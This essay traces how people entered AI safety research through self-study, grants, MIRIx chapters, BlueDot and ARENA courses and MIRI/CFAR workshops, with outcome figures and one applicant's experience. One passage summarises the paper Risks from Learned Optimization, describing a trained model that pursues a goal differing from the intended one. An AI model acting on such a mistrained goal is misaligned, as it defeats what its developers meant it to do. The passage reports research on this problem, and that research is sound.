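*Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, a LessWrong post from early 2022, compares theoretical work with safety research based on machine learning. A machine-learning researcher can submit a paper, and passing review earns it some credit anywhere in the field. Theorists mostly wrote forum posts, which readers vote on partly for popularity or ease of reading. General training programmes might not have anyone able to judge theoretical work. Theorists also had little company. One commenter recalled an AI safety session at an effective altruism conference with about twelve tables, each for a different topic. Nearly all were full, but the agent foundations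 table had two people.

Theorists also had fewer other job options if they didn't get into safety research. Someone who has learned machine learning can usually take a well-paid job in industry instead, but few employers are looking for people who know provability logic.

One commenter argued that these difficulties come from the research itself. Nobody yet knows which concepts or skills the problem requires, so nobody can teach them or test newcomers on them. MIRI's internships and workshops had produced few new theorists. The commenter thought that a training route that spared people from finding their own way would select people unsuited to the work.

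The original poster answered that the existing route also selects people who have savings or live near San Francisco. That seems right. The poster estimates that a newcomer needs enough money for three to twelve months, and being able to go unpaid for that long is little indication of a person's judgement as a researcher.

People tried to get feedback by writing in public, which helped but had drawbacks. Turner worried about upvotes and about someone harshly criticizing his posts, and he thinks this made him too cautious about saying what he believed. Another commenter on the 2022 post compared LessWrong to crabs in a bucket, because posts attacking someone else's approach got more attention than posts proposing a new one.

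A mentor can help a researcher more than a comment thread can. *Some advice on independent research* recommends independent work mainly to people who already have some research skills or whose ideas don't fit any existing group. It suggests that even people with such ideas should eventually find a mentor.

### Wentworth's guide, and later advice

Wentworth wrote the best-known guide to working independently. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things and got his first grant in late 2019. In 2021 he was 29 and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. He had never been to graduate school, though he says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a doctoral programme.

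Wentworth (2021) wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* for people who already have roughly graduate-level technical skills. He advises them to read enough to know which strategies have failed and to pick up some of the field's vocabulary. He then wants them to answer two questions that the mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask colleagues at Bell Labs: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? Wentworth thinks beginners' most common mistake is to have no idea what the main obstacles are or how their work would deal with them.

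Next, he wants newcomers to write up and post their strategy and the intuitions behind it, starting with examples, because other researchers may not share any of their assumptions. Experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, but he says they are much more likely to comment if someone messages them to ask.

He also advises people to use knowledge that others in the field lack. His own ideas drew on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. His *Study Guide* recommends studying a great deal, though he expects most alignment researchers to disagree. One researcher who did disagree, in a reply to Turner's retrospective, loved science and had spent a lot of time on it, but guessed that applied mathematics and computer science would have been more useful per hour, and reported that Soares hadn't found physics very helpful either. Much of the disagreement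 depends on whether the field already has the right concepts. A newcomer should learn those concepts if it does; otherwise, wide reading is a reasonable way to look for better ones, though the search will often fail.

Wentworth's guide also differs from MIRI's early recruiting on age. He thought the field had drawn too heavily on undergraduates, who hadn't had time to gain broad technical knowledge, and he wanted more postgraduates and junior academics.

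He refers readers who find his tone daunting to the story of Steve Byrnes, who took up alignment in March 2019 as a hobby alongside a full-time job and children. At first, Byrnes hoped only to leave helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas were bad. He wrote about better ones for roughly a year and then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which rejected him but explained what was missing. Someone passed the application on, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant.

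More recent advice for technical work puts less weight on preparation. In *Asking for AI safety career advice*, an undergraduate asked LessWrong where to begin and learned that the standard answer for technical research was to work through the ARENA curriculum, which is mostly programming exercises. *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* focuses on machine-learning programming and replicating published papers. Careers advisers now tell people to read a little and then try a project that takes a weekend or a few evenings, such as writing a blog post about a think tank's report.

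Small projects partly solve the feedback problem. Someone replicating a paper can compare their numbers with the published ones the same day, and can find out within a weekend if they hate the work. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* adds that people in the field are willing to help, so it is worth emailing researchers about their papers and going to conferences and shared offices.

People may choose projects because they are easy to finish. Turner made this mistake with theorems, staying with familiar problems because it felt good to prove things, and a beginner in machine learning could do the same with experiments.

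### Grants for full-time study

The best-documented grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) round gave $875,150 to 21 recipients, an average of about $42,000 each. That round was larger than planned because a donor unexpectedly gave about $715,000 and the fund reopened applications for two more weeks. The *August 2019* (2019) round gave $415,697 to 13 recipients, or about $32,000 each. These averages cover many kinds of project. Daniel Demski received $30,000 for independent research on agent foundations, after attending summer programmes run with MIRI. One estimate puts a year of funded study at $53,000.

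Some grants were shorter. *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* describes a retraining programme that Shlegeris managed at MIRI before he led Redwood. MIRI paid people to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into safety work more easily. This was a striking use of MIRI's money because its own reading list had left out machine learning a few years before.

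Funders asked for little paperwork. Wentworth's applications took him about a day each, and decisions came back in roughly a month. The hard part was the work that had to come first. Oliver Habryka, who was a manager of the fund as well as head of the LessWrong team, told him that a successful applicant for alignment research usually had one of three things:

- an application that showed a clear understanding of the alignment problem and a real research strategy, which was rare
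- a reference from someone the fund's managers knew and trusted
- public writing that showed the same understanding, such as LessWrong posts

Wentworth expected most newcomers to need the third. He guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers to Hamming's questions got funded, but he was a successful applicant and called his account speculative.

Funding was briefly easier to get. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which distributed money from the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, backed a data scientist who then quit their job to work out how to contribute to AI safety. They had spent only about 75 hours on the subject when they wrote a guide for other beginners. The exchange collapsed that November, which ended the fund.

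### What the 2018–2019 grants produced

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the researcher Nuño Sempere examined how the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019 had gone. The recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each one on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged the results against what one might have expected when the fund made the grant. He mostly didn't contact recipients, partly to save money and partly to see how much an outsider could learn without asking them. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

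| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they accounted for 41% of the money. Sempere summarized this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. He found it disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that backs risky projects hoping a few will turn out very well.

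Sempere could say least about the group that received the most money, which contained six grants. The success rate is between 48%, if all six failed, and 74%, if all six succeeded. He first assumed that no trace online meant no result. When he followed up some of the cases, he found that people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so the lower figure is probably too pessimistic.

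The evaluation is thin evidence about self-study. It rests on the quick judgements of one person, Sempere, who kept most of the individual verdicts private to spare the recipients. The 23 grants also weren't all for study or research. Of the two verdicts he published, one concerns Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment and whose average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. The other concerns a meeting place for rationalists and effective altruists in Moscow. Sempere gave no separate figure for people learning to do research.

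Sempere's most useful finding for funders is that recipients who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. This suggests letting people start unpaid and funding them once they have shown they can do the work, as happened with Wentworth and Byrnes. He notes that such a system has drawbacks. One is that it excludes people who can't afford to work unpaid, which was the complaint in the 2022 post about theoretical research.

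By 2026, many of the programmes that pay newcomers while they learn also provide a mentor. The MATS stipend is less cash than the roughly $7,500 a month Wentworth was making in 2021, but fellows no longer have to find a research strategy alone before anyone will fund their work. Most applicants don't get in, though, and many have probably gone back to studying by themselves.

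## Studying together: local chapters, reading groups and taught courses

People who study in a group have a deadline, because the others expect them to have done the reading. They also have someone to spot mistakes in their proofs, and they hear about grants and programmes they hadn't known existed. Many newcomers didn't know what help was available. When AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers, ran a survey in early 2021, a substantial fraction of respondents asked for help that already existed. The survey's organiser, commenting under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, could no longer remember the percentage but thought it was between 20% and 70%.

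### MIRIx chapters

The idea for MIRI's local chapters came from outside MIRI. In April 2014 Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, invited LessWrong readers to a one-day workshop on Friendly AI. Garrabrant (2014) explained in *Southern California FAI Workshop* that the hosts belonged to the local LessWrong meetup and were connected with MIRI only because some of them had attended its workshops. MIRI paid for the food. Guests didn't need to know anything about AI, but they needed enough mathematics to follow MIRI's papers, and he suggested five to look at beforehand. After the workshop officially ended, the hosts spent seven more hours discussing a way of assigning probabilities that turned out to be a dead end.

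The group first called the event a mini-MIRI workshop. MIRI objected that the name made it sound like one of MIRI's own workshops, and suggested "MIRIx", after the independently organised TEDx talks.

A month later, MIRI (2014) offered to fund similar workshops anywhere. Mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers could apply to have their expenses reimbursed. A workshop could be several days of work on one problem, or just friends reading MIRI's papers, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner. Sometimes a MIRI researcher came to the first meeting, or joined by Skype, to teach and answer questions. MIRI said it wanted more people to think about AI safety, and wanted to find people to invite to its own workshops and to hire.

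A meeting at the University of Waterloo in Canada in February 2015 was probably fairly typical. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes four people going through three papers on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. They spent most of the day on one paper, and worked out why its rule for updating beliefs used a particular measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. They also found gaps in their knowledge, since the paper drew on at least five fields, and Eisenstat concluded that logic was the most important one to learn. He passed on Soares's recommendation of a logic textbook, though he had read only a few chapters of it, and offered to give lectures.

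MIRI sponsored 36 such events in 2015 (Malo Bourgon, *2015 in review*, 2016). Its final list has 15 chapters, including ones in Kagoshima and Zagreb. MIRI closed the programme in 2024.

### From a Los Angeles chapter to "Logical Induction"

Garrabrant's career is the clearest case of a chapter leading to research. According to his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, in December 2013 he described a proposal for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements to Abram Demski, whom he took for another clever person at the Los Angeles meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same problem. They started the workshop partly to think about the proposal, which they later abandoned. Garrabrant had not yet contacted MIRI.

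In August 2014 the two of them visited MIRI to talk about the problem. Soon afterwards Garrabrant gave the chapter a new project, which he called the Benford test. It uses the sequence 3↑ⁿ3. The first number is 27, the second is about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody will ever know the first digit of the third number. Although the digit is fixed and involves no chance, a reasoner with limited time can still ask how likely it is to be a 1.

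The best answer comes from Benford's law. In many mathematical sequences, including the powers of 3, the first digit is *d* with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). For *d* = 1 that is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. Let *sₙ* be the statement "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", and let *M* be an algorithm that has to give each statement a probability within a time limit. *M* passes the test if

*M*(*sₙ*) → log₁₀ 2 as *n* → ∞

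A programmer could pass the test by typing in 0.301. The group therefore wanted an algorithm that would work for any suitable sequence of statements whose truth and falsehood no fast enough program could distinguish from flips of a coin with a fixed bias *p*. The algorithm's probabilities should approach *p*.

After the chapter had tried for about six months, Garrabrant found an algorithm that worked in March 2015, though he calls it "really hacky and ugly". Roughly, it judges a statement by finding a simple class of similar statements that it has had time to settle, and checking how often those were true. He asked MIRI for a summer job to write it up, and became a contractor instead. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) gives the proof. Demski was one of its six authors. Another, Evan Lloyd, presented it at a conference the following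 summer on behalf of the Los Angeles chapter (MIRI, 2016).

Garrabrant joined MIRI full-time in December 2015. Two months later, he saw how to combine the Benford test with a second goal, that the probabilities should eventually settle and be consistent with one another. He treated the probabilities as prices in a betting market. The market is acceptable if no gambler who starts with finite wealth, sees each day's prices and bets at will can make unlimited profits. One kind of gambler can exploit a market that fails the Benford test, and another kind can exploit one that never becomes consistent, so this condition rules out both failures. That same day, he and his colleague Jessica Taylor showed that such a market could be built if each gambler's bets changed continuously with the prices. The work became the paper *Logical Induction* (2016), with Garrabrant as first author.

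Garrabrant reached MIRI by way of a MIRIx chapter, but he also went to a MIRI workshop in May 2015 and its summer fellows programme in July. Bourgon says that the summer's workshops and the fellows programme led directly to the job offer. The chapter had helped earlier by giving him colleagues for a problem that hardly anyone else was working on. That was due in good part to the LessWrong meetup, where he had met Demski before MIRIx existed. He might well have got to MIRI without the chapter or the meetup, since the only reason he gives for not having applied to a workshop is that he "was dumb".

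Eisenstat's case is harder to interpret. MIRI hired him from Google two years after the Waterloo meeting (MIRI 2017). By then he had also disproved two versions of a conjecture that grew out of a 2015 MIRI workshop, so MIRI had better evidence of his ability than a report on a reading day.

### MIRI's advice to chapters

In March 2019, MIRI published the *Alignment Research Field Guide* for groups that were starting up or expanding in Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver (MIRI, 2019). The guide compares alignment to moving a solid iron cube one metre on a side. About 150 people would be strong enough to lift it, but only about ten can stand around it. MIRI hoped that chapters would give more people a way to contribute, and didn't want to decide for itself which ideas were worth pursuing.

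The guide warns against studying first and contributing later, as many readers of MIRI's own reading list had done, because there is always more to read and nobody can tell in advance how much is enough. It advises members to list the things that confuse them, pick whichever seems most interesting, and keep restating it until they have a claim that is definitely true or false. MIRI wanted fewer than half of a chapter's meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, to centre on existing material.

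MIRI advises founders to try doing research with one or two partners before inviting another three to six people. At the first large meeting, the group should elect a president so that someone has the authority to choose between good options. People should propose questions, split into small groups for 45 minutes, then come back together to compare notes and take a break. MIRI thinks organisers nearly always spend too little on food, and asks them to work out what a 15% improvement in the group's thinking and mood would be worth.

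The best-known part of MIRI's advice is about conversation. At any moment, mostly two people should be talking. The "transmitter" tries to get an idea across, even a half-formed one. The "receiver" restates it, takes notes on the whiteboard and asks questions that distinguish between two possible meanings. The receiver looks for fatal flaws only once the idea is clear. Everyone else should say less than about a tenth of the words, and speak mainly when the two are talking past each other.

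MIRI called these models of group behaviour "half-baked" and based them on its own experience. One reader who had run a meetup in Paris recognised the problem they address. He had prepared an evening on a method for training AI from human preferences, with readings at several levels of difficulty. Partway through, he found that none of his well-qualified guests could describe the basic set-up of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He stopped lecturing and asked what they would do if they were the only alignment researcher left on Earth. The discussion presumably taught them no more about reinforcement learning, but he found it the most interesting he had that year.

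Starting from curiosity suited Garrabrant and Demski, who already knew the mathematics, but it was less suited to the Waterloo group, which needed to learn logic, or the Paris group, which needed a course.

### From reading groups to courses

The Cambridge reading groups that became BlueDot Impact started in 2021. BlueDot Impact says they began because the important ideas and arguments were "scattered across the internet". Their course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, organized the readings into a curriculum written by Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. It began with what human-level AI might be like and how a system could acquire goals that nobody intended, then covered proposed remedies, such as training on human feedback and examining a model's internal workings. Each week participants read the set material on their own and discussed it in a small group with a facilitator.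 At the end they did a project.

A facilitator doesn't have to be an expert, so this format is much easier to copy than a MIRIx workshop. But the early version was loosely run. In 2022 the discussion plans were a few open-ended prompts, and the organisers sent last-minute messages to find facilitators and didn't reliably know who had attended or done the reading.

BlueDot has since made its courses stricter. Participants do exercises before they meet, tick off each reading and log in to each session. BlueDot breaks up groups with poor attendance so that the remaining members can join livelier ones. Its facilitators are paid, lead five to ten groups each, and must run a mock discussion before BlueDot hires them. By early 2026 the technical course took six weeks part-time, and the governance course took five weeks part-time or five days full-time.

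BlueDot Impact says it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and it moved to monthly courses in 2025. It says more than 10,000 people in total have taken a course, but it does not give the share who finished.

Local groups also run versions of the course. BlueDot Impact lets them use its discussion documents, software and facilitator training materials. In 2025 one network offered local organisers a shared eight-week course, followed by an optional four-week project. *AI Safety Collab 2025 local organizer sign ups open* reports that 63% of participants completed an earlier round and that satisfaction averaged 8.9 out of 10. More than a third dropped out, so the satisfaction score depends a lot on whether the organisers surveyed them.

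### What became of the 2022 class

The best employment figures for a discussion course come from BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 alignment course. The course received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of £440 per student. (BlueDot's history of itself gives 400 participants for that year's first course, without explaining the difference.) Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, they looked up each person's LinkedIn profile, website and posts, and sent a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people, or 36%, were then working on AI safety roughly full-time.

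Because staff searched for everybody, this figure is much less subject to response bias than one from an ordinary alumni survey. It still depends on the staff's judgement of what counts as safety work, and BlueDot had an obvious interest in the result.

The increase was 105 people, 85 of whom had said when they applied that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or hadn't made plans, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. If that is true of all 20, the counterfactual share *s* was about 0.19.

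Even so, the course looks cheap. The whole class cost about £150,000, or about £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20. These figures exclude any money spent on the same people over the next two years by other programmes, which may also count them as successes. They also exclude the benefit to the other 85, who BlueDot says found jobs sooner because of the course, though it doesn't say how many or how much sooner.

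BlueDot can't say how many of the 123 went to the discussions because its attendance records that year were so poor. Someone who accepted a place, dropped out after a week and later joined a safety organisation counts as a graduate. BlueDot could have made a rough comparison by looking up the 108 applicants it turned down. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, but if a quarter of them had also found safety jobs, the 36% would look much less impressive.

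There is no equivalent figure for the much larger classes since then. When its total was over 7,000, BlueDot said that "hundreds" of graduates worked at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. That could be from about 3% to 14% of that total, and it covers only three employers.

Participants' intentions are a poor substitute for evidence of what they later did. Of 61 people who answered a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals, the vast majority said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship afterwards. Only two planned to seek funding, which surprised the analyst.

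### ARENA

A discussion course can teach the arguments, but technical safety jobs also require programming. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches programming full-time in a London office that several safety organisations share. ARENA scheduled its ninth round for 5 October to 6 November 2026 and expected to accept about 30 people.

The first week is optional and covers the basics of neural networks. In the second, participants build a small language model and study methods for understanding what goes on inside one. The third covers reinforcement learning, including its use in training chatbots, and the fourth covers evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. In the last week, participants do a project, usually replicating a paper. On most days they work through exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call.

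Applicants to ARENA need to program well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. ARENA pays no stipend, but it covers travel, visas, housing and food. It hasn't given a cost per participant for its latest rounds, but five weeks of housing and teaching in London must cost many times BlueDot's £440.

ARENA is a selective course, and it says it is not a true entry-level programme. It received 571 applications for its eighth round, in May and June 2026, and 27 people started. ARENA's report lists 30 offers in one place and 35 in another, but 35 fits better because eight people couldn't come. Of the 26 who finished, twelve had doctorates or were working on them, and eight had already done some AI safety work.

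All 26 filled in surveys before the course and on the last day, so the only missing replies were from the person who left. They rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 9.7 for ARENA's previous round and 8.9 for the one before. Around ten complained about the morning lectures, most often that they were rushed, and some people got through only about half of the material on language models.

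To measure learning, ARENA asked participants to rate their own skill from 1 to 10 and to guess how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone.

| Week | Skill before | Skill after | Weeks needed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Language models and their inner workings | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

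Participants guessed that learning the four weeks of material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks in total. They thought they could have learned the evaluations material almost as quickly by themselves. The estimate for the language-model week has fallen from 3.5 weeks two rounds earlier to 2.4. ARENA doesn't explain the drop, but its latest intake was more academic, and AI tutors have probably made studying alone easier.

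ARENA may help participants more by getting them to do the work than by speeding up their learning. One participant said the course hadn't taught the material much faster than they could have taught themselves, but had given them the structure and motivation to do it. Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of it alone. ARENA puts its exercises online for anyone to use, so its London programme mostly adds teaching and the company of other participants.

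Self-ratings are a weak measure of learning. Someone who has just spent a week building a reinforcement-learning agent will feel more confident, and may also have a better idea of what a 10 looks like. ARENA tried to check for this by asking participants whether their first ratings had been accurate, though their answers are also self-ratings. Most said yes, a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought they had rated themselves too high.

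No course described here appears to have measured learning against a comparison group. ARENA could do so fairly easily, because it already gives applicants a coding test. It could give a second test a few months later to participants and to applicants who narrowly missed a place, many of whom will have worked through the free exercises at home.

ARENA also collected its employment figures very early, on the last day of the course. Six participants had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all had received their offers before the course began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were at ARENA. Another eight were applying for jobs and five planned to. ARENA calls this "an exceptional return", but only those two hiring processes can clearly be credited to the course.

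TARA, a part-time course in Asian and Australasian cities, has followed its graduates for longer. It spreads ARENA's curriculum over 14 weeks, with classes on Saturdays, so that people can keep their jobs. Within a year, nine of the 15 graduates it tracked from 2025 had a fellowship or a role in AI safety. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to over 80%. The figure also combines jobs with fellowships, and fellows are usually still in training.

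## MIRI and CFAR workshops as a way of finding researchers, 2012 to 2020

MIRI wanted a few people who could do original research, and it tried to find them by spending days or weeks with candidates. Finishing a reading list or a course shows that someone can learn mathematics or attend every week, but not that they can do such research. Between 2012 and 2020 MIRI held mathematics workshops, a summer programme and a series of short retreats for programmers, and CFAR helped to run the summer programme and the retreats. Participants learned about AI risk, and MIRI spent much more time with them than most employers spend with a job applicant.

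### The mathematics workshops

MIRI (2014) wanted people with "a strong mathematics background" for its mathematics workshops. It told them to apply even if no date suited them, so that it could tell them about later workshops long before the public announcements. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 25 workshops between April 2013 and July 2018, all but one in Berkeley.

The workshops in the second half of 2013 each lasted a week and had 8 to 13 participants, including Yudkowsky. The participants worked on open problems from MIRI's research. In September 2013, for instance, the group looked for questions in decision theory that were precise enough to work on and made up new puzzles for testing theories. It also extended a result about cooperation between programs that had led to a paper after a three-week workshop that April.

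That result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and one of them cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It isn't obvious what this program will do against a copy of itself, since each one's choice depends on the other's. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If there is a proof of P, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. That follows from the code, so one can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, the same theorem that stops an agent from fully trusting its successor, P then has a proof, and both programs cooperate. No opponent can take advantage of the program, because it never cooperates without a proof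 that its opponent will cooperate too.

Participants in the July workshop found an obstacle. They proved that if a reasoner grows steadily more confident in true statements of the form "every number has property A", as a scientist might with a law that keeps passing tests, its confidence in some true statements of the form "for every number there is another with property B" can sink to zero.

A week of this work was a good test for the job, because MIRI's researchers did much the same thing all year. MIRI hired Soares about four months after his first workshop.

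At least eight people attended a workshop while working or studying elsewhere and appear on a later list of MIRI researchers: Soares, Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat, Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. That is a large share of a small team. But Garrabrant and Demski were working on one of MIRI's problems before they had anything to do with the institute, so the workshops may have done more to help MIRI choose among interested mathematicians than to get mathematicians interested.

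In the summer of 2015, MIRI held six three-day workshops to introduce new people to its research. Each covered one topic, with four MIRI staff and five to seven guests. At least three of the 40 guests later joined MIRI's staff. Others became prominent elsewhere, including Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind and Jan Leike, who went on to lead alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Berkeley workshop probably explains little of Leike's career, since he had already been to MIRI's Oxford workshop in 2013.

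### The Summer Fellows Program

MIRI and CFAR first ran the Summer Fellows Program in July 2015. It was a last-minute idea, and one LessWrong reader complained that the best candidates would already have plans for the summer. The organisers had worried about this too, but were pleased with the number and quality of applications. They said the programme would not have been possible a year earlier, because AI risk had only just become respectable enough to interest many mathematicians.

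At the fifth programme, in August 2019, fellows spent 15 days at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, with free food and lodging. The announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program*, called for mathematicians and programmers who were serious about making technical progress on alignment. Fellows had to stay on site and keep the time free of other deadlines. They began with an overview of CFAR's reasoning techniques and MIRI's view of AI safety, then spent several days doing research with MIRI staff.

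The organisers wanted fellows to understand their own biases, notice gaps in arguments about the future of AI, learn where the field's leaders disagreed and make progress on open questions. Making progress on open questions was closest to what MIRI needed in an employee. MIRI said it generally hired agent foundations researchers from people it had got to know through visits and events such as this one.

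The programme became much harder to get into: 50 people applied for 20 places in 2017, and more than 170 applied for 30 places in 2018 (MIRI, 2018). The 2018 programme was more mathematical, and MIRI thought it was better than earlier ones at engaging with the problems and starting lasting collaborations. Researchers from other groups also came. CHAI (2018), the Berkeley center where Turner was an intern that summer, reports that its researcher Daniel Filan attended and discussed alignment problems with MIRI's staff and the newcomers.

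On 10 July 2018 the fellows all spent the day writing up ideas for the Alignment Forum, a new site for technical discussion. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 resulting posts. The exercise also gave MIRI a sample of how the fellows thought without help.

The programme repeated the exercise in 2019. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) highlights posts by Wentworth and by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*. Wentworth got his first grant a few months later, and the posts may have helped him get it.

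The best-known research connected with the summer programme is a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. It examines when training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and how that goal might differ from the one the training was supposed to instil. The paper's term for this kind of learned search is mesa-optimisation. For example, a program trained to reach the exit of a maze, where the exit is always green, might learn to head for green things instead, and nobody would notice until it met a maze with a red exit. Shlegeris wrote in 2019 that he wished more people interested in AI safety understood these ideas.

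The collaboration behind the paper seems to have begun at the 2018 programme, which apparently supplied most of the team. The paper's first author, Evan Hubinger, was an undergraduate and a MIRI intern at the time. He later said in an interview that he had gone to the programme and worked on the paper with Vladimir Mikulik and others. A third author, Joar Skalse, wrote one of the 28 posts. However, MIRI already had early research on the topic, which its interns were writing up that summer, and Garrabrant was also one of the paper's authors.

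### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

MIRI's needs changed in 2017 and 2018 because it had started new research that involved building software. It wanted to hire ten more research staff by the end of 2019. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) explains that the new work would benefit more from a large team and required skills that were much easier to hire. MIRI also decided to keep most of this research secret by default, so engineers who might have wanted to join couldn't judge the work by reading it.

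MIRI and CFAR began the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops in February 2018 and held about nine a year. Each workshop had about 15 participants and lasted four days, not counting travel. MIRI described the series that summer as invite-only and "targeted at potential future hires" with strong engineering backgrounds. The organisers also accepted some people who weren't computer scientists, including an economist.

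The workshop organizers recruited heavily among functional programmers, who build software out of mathematical functions and tend to like abstract reasoning. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* says that their ways of thinking seemed well suited to the problem of AI risk. Participants paid nothing, and MIRI covered their travel from anywhere in the world.

A typical day had talks, classes, discussions and walks in the morning and afternoon, with frequent breaks, and games or a night hike in the evening. Sessions lasted a little over an hour. Staff usually taught each one several times to different small groups, so that people met everyone and could ask questions. Some sessions covered AI forecasting and ideas about where the technical problems lay. In others, staff taught CFAR's techniques, such as "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for the underlying point that would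 change both their minds. The workshops also included "circling", a group exercise in which people talk about what they are feeling at that moment.

MIRI said it wanted to help participants work out whether and how to contribute to AI safety, and to learn whether they might want to join MIRI or another group. It gained one full-time employee and four interns from the 2018 workshops, and about ten other participants had good prospects of joining within a year. Several more went to other safety organisations. The full-time recruit was presumably Ben Weinstein-Raun, a software engineer who had worked on self-driving cars and joined after attending a workshop.

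At 15 people each, the eight workshops that year would have had about 120 participants. Fewer than one in a hundred had joined MIRI full-time by May 2019, when MIRI published these figures. The mathematics workshops had a higher rate, but the comparison is a little unfair because many of the mathematicians already knew MIRI's work and MIRI had several more years to hire them.

The retreats were also expensive. MIRI spent $3.75 million in 2018, about $950,000 more than it had planned, and named recruitment as the largest use of the extra money. It gave no separate figure for the retreats, so the cost per recruit is unknown. It reported spending about $170,000 on nine research interns, or roughly $19,000 each. By May 2019 it had offered jobs to two of them and was interested in a third.

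### One applicant's experience

A former postdoctoral researcher from France, who specialised in logic and automata theory, later published a long account of applying to MIRI. In February 2019, Yudkowsky shared a Facebook post in which Shlegeris, who handled much of MIRI's recruiting, encouraged every software engineer in effective altruism to apply if they could imagine wanting to work there. The researcher wasn't quite a software engineer or an effective altruist, but he applied for an internship.

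He took an easy online quiz and had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, the second one technical. MIRI then invited him to a workshop in California and gave him a two-day programming task. It paid him for the 14 hours of work, and he earned more in two hours than a French doctoral student did in a day. He did well on the task, but still didn't know what he would do at MIRI if it hired him.

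He found the workshop awkward because it was partly a job interview. Participants in the CFAR sessions were asked to practise on a real personal problem, and his biggest problem was that he needed a salary. A staff member who helped him with it might also help decide whether he got one. In the circles, he was supposed to talk openly about his feelings to people who might be assessing him. He filled in a workshop feedback form before he knew whether he had the job.

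The interview also made the applicant less open about AI. In one session, Shlegeris compared the computing power of machines and brains to estimate when computers might be able to simulate a person, or even the whole of evolution. He then asked the group what was wrong with the argument. The applicant made only the small point that the environment would have to be simulated too. His real objection was that complicated programs don't work without a detailed plan for making them work, so raw computing power proves very little. That answer would have shown MIRI how he thought, but he kept it to himself, partly because it was hard to put into words and partly because he thought it wouldn't help him get hired.

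He said openly that he wasn't convinced the risk was as high as the staff believed. One of them told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand it. During a trip to the beach, he told Shlegeris that the workshop's double role was difficult. Shlegeris saw the problem but said they could do nothing about it. A few days after the workshop, Shlegeris emailed to say that MIRI didn't want to "move forward with you right now".

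Shlegeris replied publicly as soon as the account appeared. He said the applicant was a good programmer, but he had guessed beforehand that someone with so little background in AI safety wouldn't suit MIRI immediately. He described the workshop as a gamble that hadn't paid off. He confirmed that it had determined the decision, and thought this was reasonable. He thought he did warn applicants about the awkwardness, and wished he knew how to run things better. He also said the account misinterpreted several of the people it quoted. The applicant accepted that his memory was imperfect, but didn't recall being told about the guess and would have liked to know about it before he travelled.

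Anna Salamon, replying for CFAR, pointed out that CFAR and MIRI ran the workshops together and hoped participants would go into various AI safety careers, so recruiting for MIRI was only part of the purpose. She wrote that job applications might always be a bit awkward, but that the staff kept making small improvements. She also corrected the applicant's claim that she had given participants a rule against talking about AI safety to people who hadn't asked. She said this was her own habit and that she made exceptions.

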